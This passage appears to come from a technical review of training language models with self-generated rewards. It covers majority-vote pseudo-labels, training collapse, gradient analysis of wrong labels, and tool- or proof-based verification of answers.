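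*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* reports that the small Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 0.8% to zero. Almost all its majority labels were wrong from the start, and during training its answers to each question converged until nearly all agreed. The model had little accuracy to lose on AIME, but the drop from 39.5% to 10.9% or less on MMLU-Pro shows that self-generated rewards can also severely damage a model that began with useful knowledge.

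Rewarding confidence led to collapse more often than rewarding agreement in these experiments. RENT, which lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations, while TTRL collapsed in three. The comparison is not exact, because RENT sampled eight answers per question and TTRL sampled 32.

### Wrong labels in a large batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation, based on shared parameters, of how a model can become more accurate than its own initial majority answers, which the one-question calculation cannot explain. Each update combines gradients from many questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong labels.

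They tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled answers to mathematics questions and used the same answers to compute one update with majority labels and another with true labels. Even two updates with true labels differ if they come from different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine of the angle was 0.606 between two such updates and 0.600 between a majority-label update and a true-label update. After correction for the random choice of questions, the cosine between majority-label and true-label updates was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models.

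In Qwen3-4B-Base's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions. To a first approximation, the update toward the majority answers still increased the expected true reward on 82% of these questions, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of the wrong labels.

The underlying mathematics concerns how vectors add up. Suppose that a share f of B questions have wrong labels. Write ρ_g for the average alignment between the true gradients of different questions, and ρ_e for the average alignment between the errors that wrong labels add at right angles to the true update. If errors and gradients have similar lengths, the squared ratio of the total sideways error to the true update is

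f × [1 + (fB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

With f = 0.3 and ρ_g = 0.02, and if the wrong labels do not also shorten the update, its direction is off by these angles:

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24° | 25° |
| 256 | 13° | 19° |
| 2,560 | 4° | 17° |
| Unlimited | 0° | 17° |

Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 between true gradients on questions where the majority answer was correct, using Qwen3-4B-Base at the start of training. The alignment between majority-vote errors was at most 0.0004, about as low as for random rewards.

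Wilson and colleagues also changed true labels on purpose. If each reward flips independently with probability f, the expected update is 1 − 2f times the true one. At f = 0.3 it is 40% as long but points in the same direction, and the update also kept its direction in the experiments. In the alignment condition, random flips reduce α but leave ζ at zero, so more steps can make up for them. The update did not keep its direction when they flipped the same share of labels by a common rule, which affected the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers.

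These results explain why imperfect rewards often help, but they hold for one update at a time. Over a whole run, training on true labels still gave higher majority accuracy on new questions than training on the model's own majority answers. The batches also contained 256 different questions, whereas the AIME 2025 experiment that collapsed made 240 passes through the same 30. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when the same misconception affects many questions, or when a model returns to the same questions until errors accumulate.

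### Checking answers with tools

A calculator or a program can provide evidence the votes lack. Liao and colleagues add a second language model, the verifier, which writes a short Python program to recompute each sampled answer. If the program's output matches the answer, that answer gets ω votes instead of one.

Suppose that 30 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 12 give the right number, and the other 22 are scattered. With ω = 5, each answer that passes the check counts as five votes. If eight right answers and one of the 30 wrong answers pass, the right number wins by 8 × 5 + 4 = 44 votes to 5 + 29 = 34. If ten of the 30 pass instead of one, the wrong number wins by 70 votes to 44.

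Tool verification did better than TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Original model | TTRL | With tool verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

The gain of 5 percentage points on AIME amounts to one and a half questions, and many of the other gains are within the variation between runs. All 15 comparisons changed in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

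A verifier of the same size as the trained model raised accuracy on AIME from 15.8% to 18.3% without running code, and to 20.8% with code, so the model's checking and the code execution each contributed half of the gain. With tool verification, 16 sampled answers per question gave better results on AIME than 64 without it. Giving verified answers a weight of ω = 5 led to higher accuracy than ω = 2, ω = 10, or counting only verified answers.

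A poor verifier makes results worse. A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 14.3% with a verifier of the same size, compared with 15.7% under plain TTRL. The verifier often copied the proposed answer into its program and printed it, or wrote code that did not run. Letting the trained model call tools itself also gave worse results than TTRL. Liao and colleagues attribute this to errors in tool use mixing with errors in reasoning.

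*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a stricter check, in which a majority vote selects an answer and an automatic proof attempt determines the reward. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on difficult benchmarks rose more steadily over 150 steps than with TTRL. Checking the second and third most common answers as well took more computation but did not improve the final accuracy on MATH problems. This may not hold for harder questions, where the correct answer is often in the minority, according to *Beyond Majority Voting*. On those questions, checking only the most common answer can reject a false majority but cannot find the right answer.

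### Which earlier results apply

The distinction between bias and noise in the theory for image classifiers also applies here. Sampling more answers reduces the noise in the labels, just as larger batches reduce the noise in gradients, but neither corrects a proxy that points the wrong way. Unlike ζ, which is a fixed constant in the alignment condition, the share of wrong majorities changes as the model trains.

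Nobody has shown that majority-vote training meets the conditions of the theorem by Zhou and colleagues on the number of steps. The theorem assumes a strongly convex proxy, which has a single minimum. With two possible answers, the majority proxy is lowest at both p = 0 and p = 1, and a hundred such questions allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of unanimous answers. In the example with the parameter z, p reaches neither value at any finite z, so no neighbourhood of the starting model contains a minimum. The theorem's lower bound also counts fresh batches of inputs, while test-time reinforcement learning may reuse the same 30 questions and draw thousands of samples for each.

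Alignment is easier to transfer. In the one-question example, the proxy gradient equals the gradient of the true error rate 1 − p when p is above ½, and the negative of that gradient when p is below ½. For a whole batch, whether the proxy gradient points the right way depends on how the gradients of the individual questions combine. Wilson and colleagues measured this with between 151 and 636 labelled questions per model.
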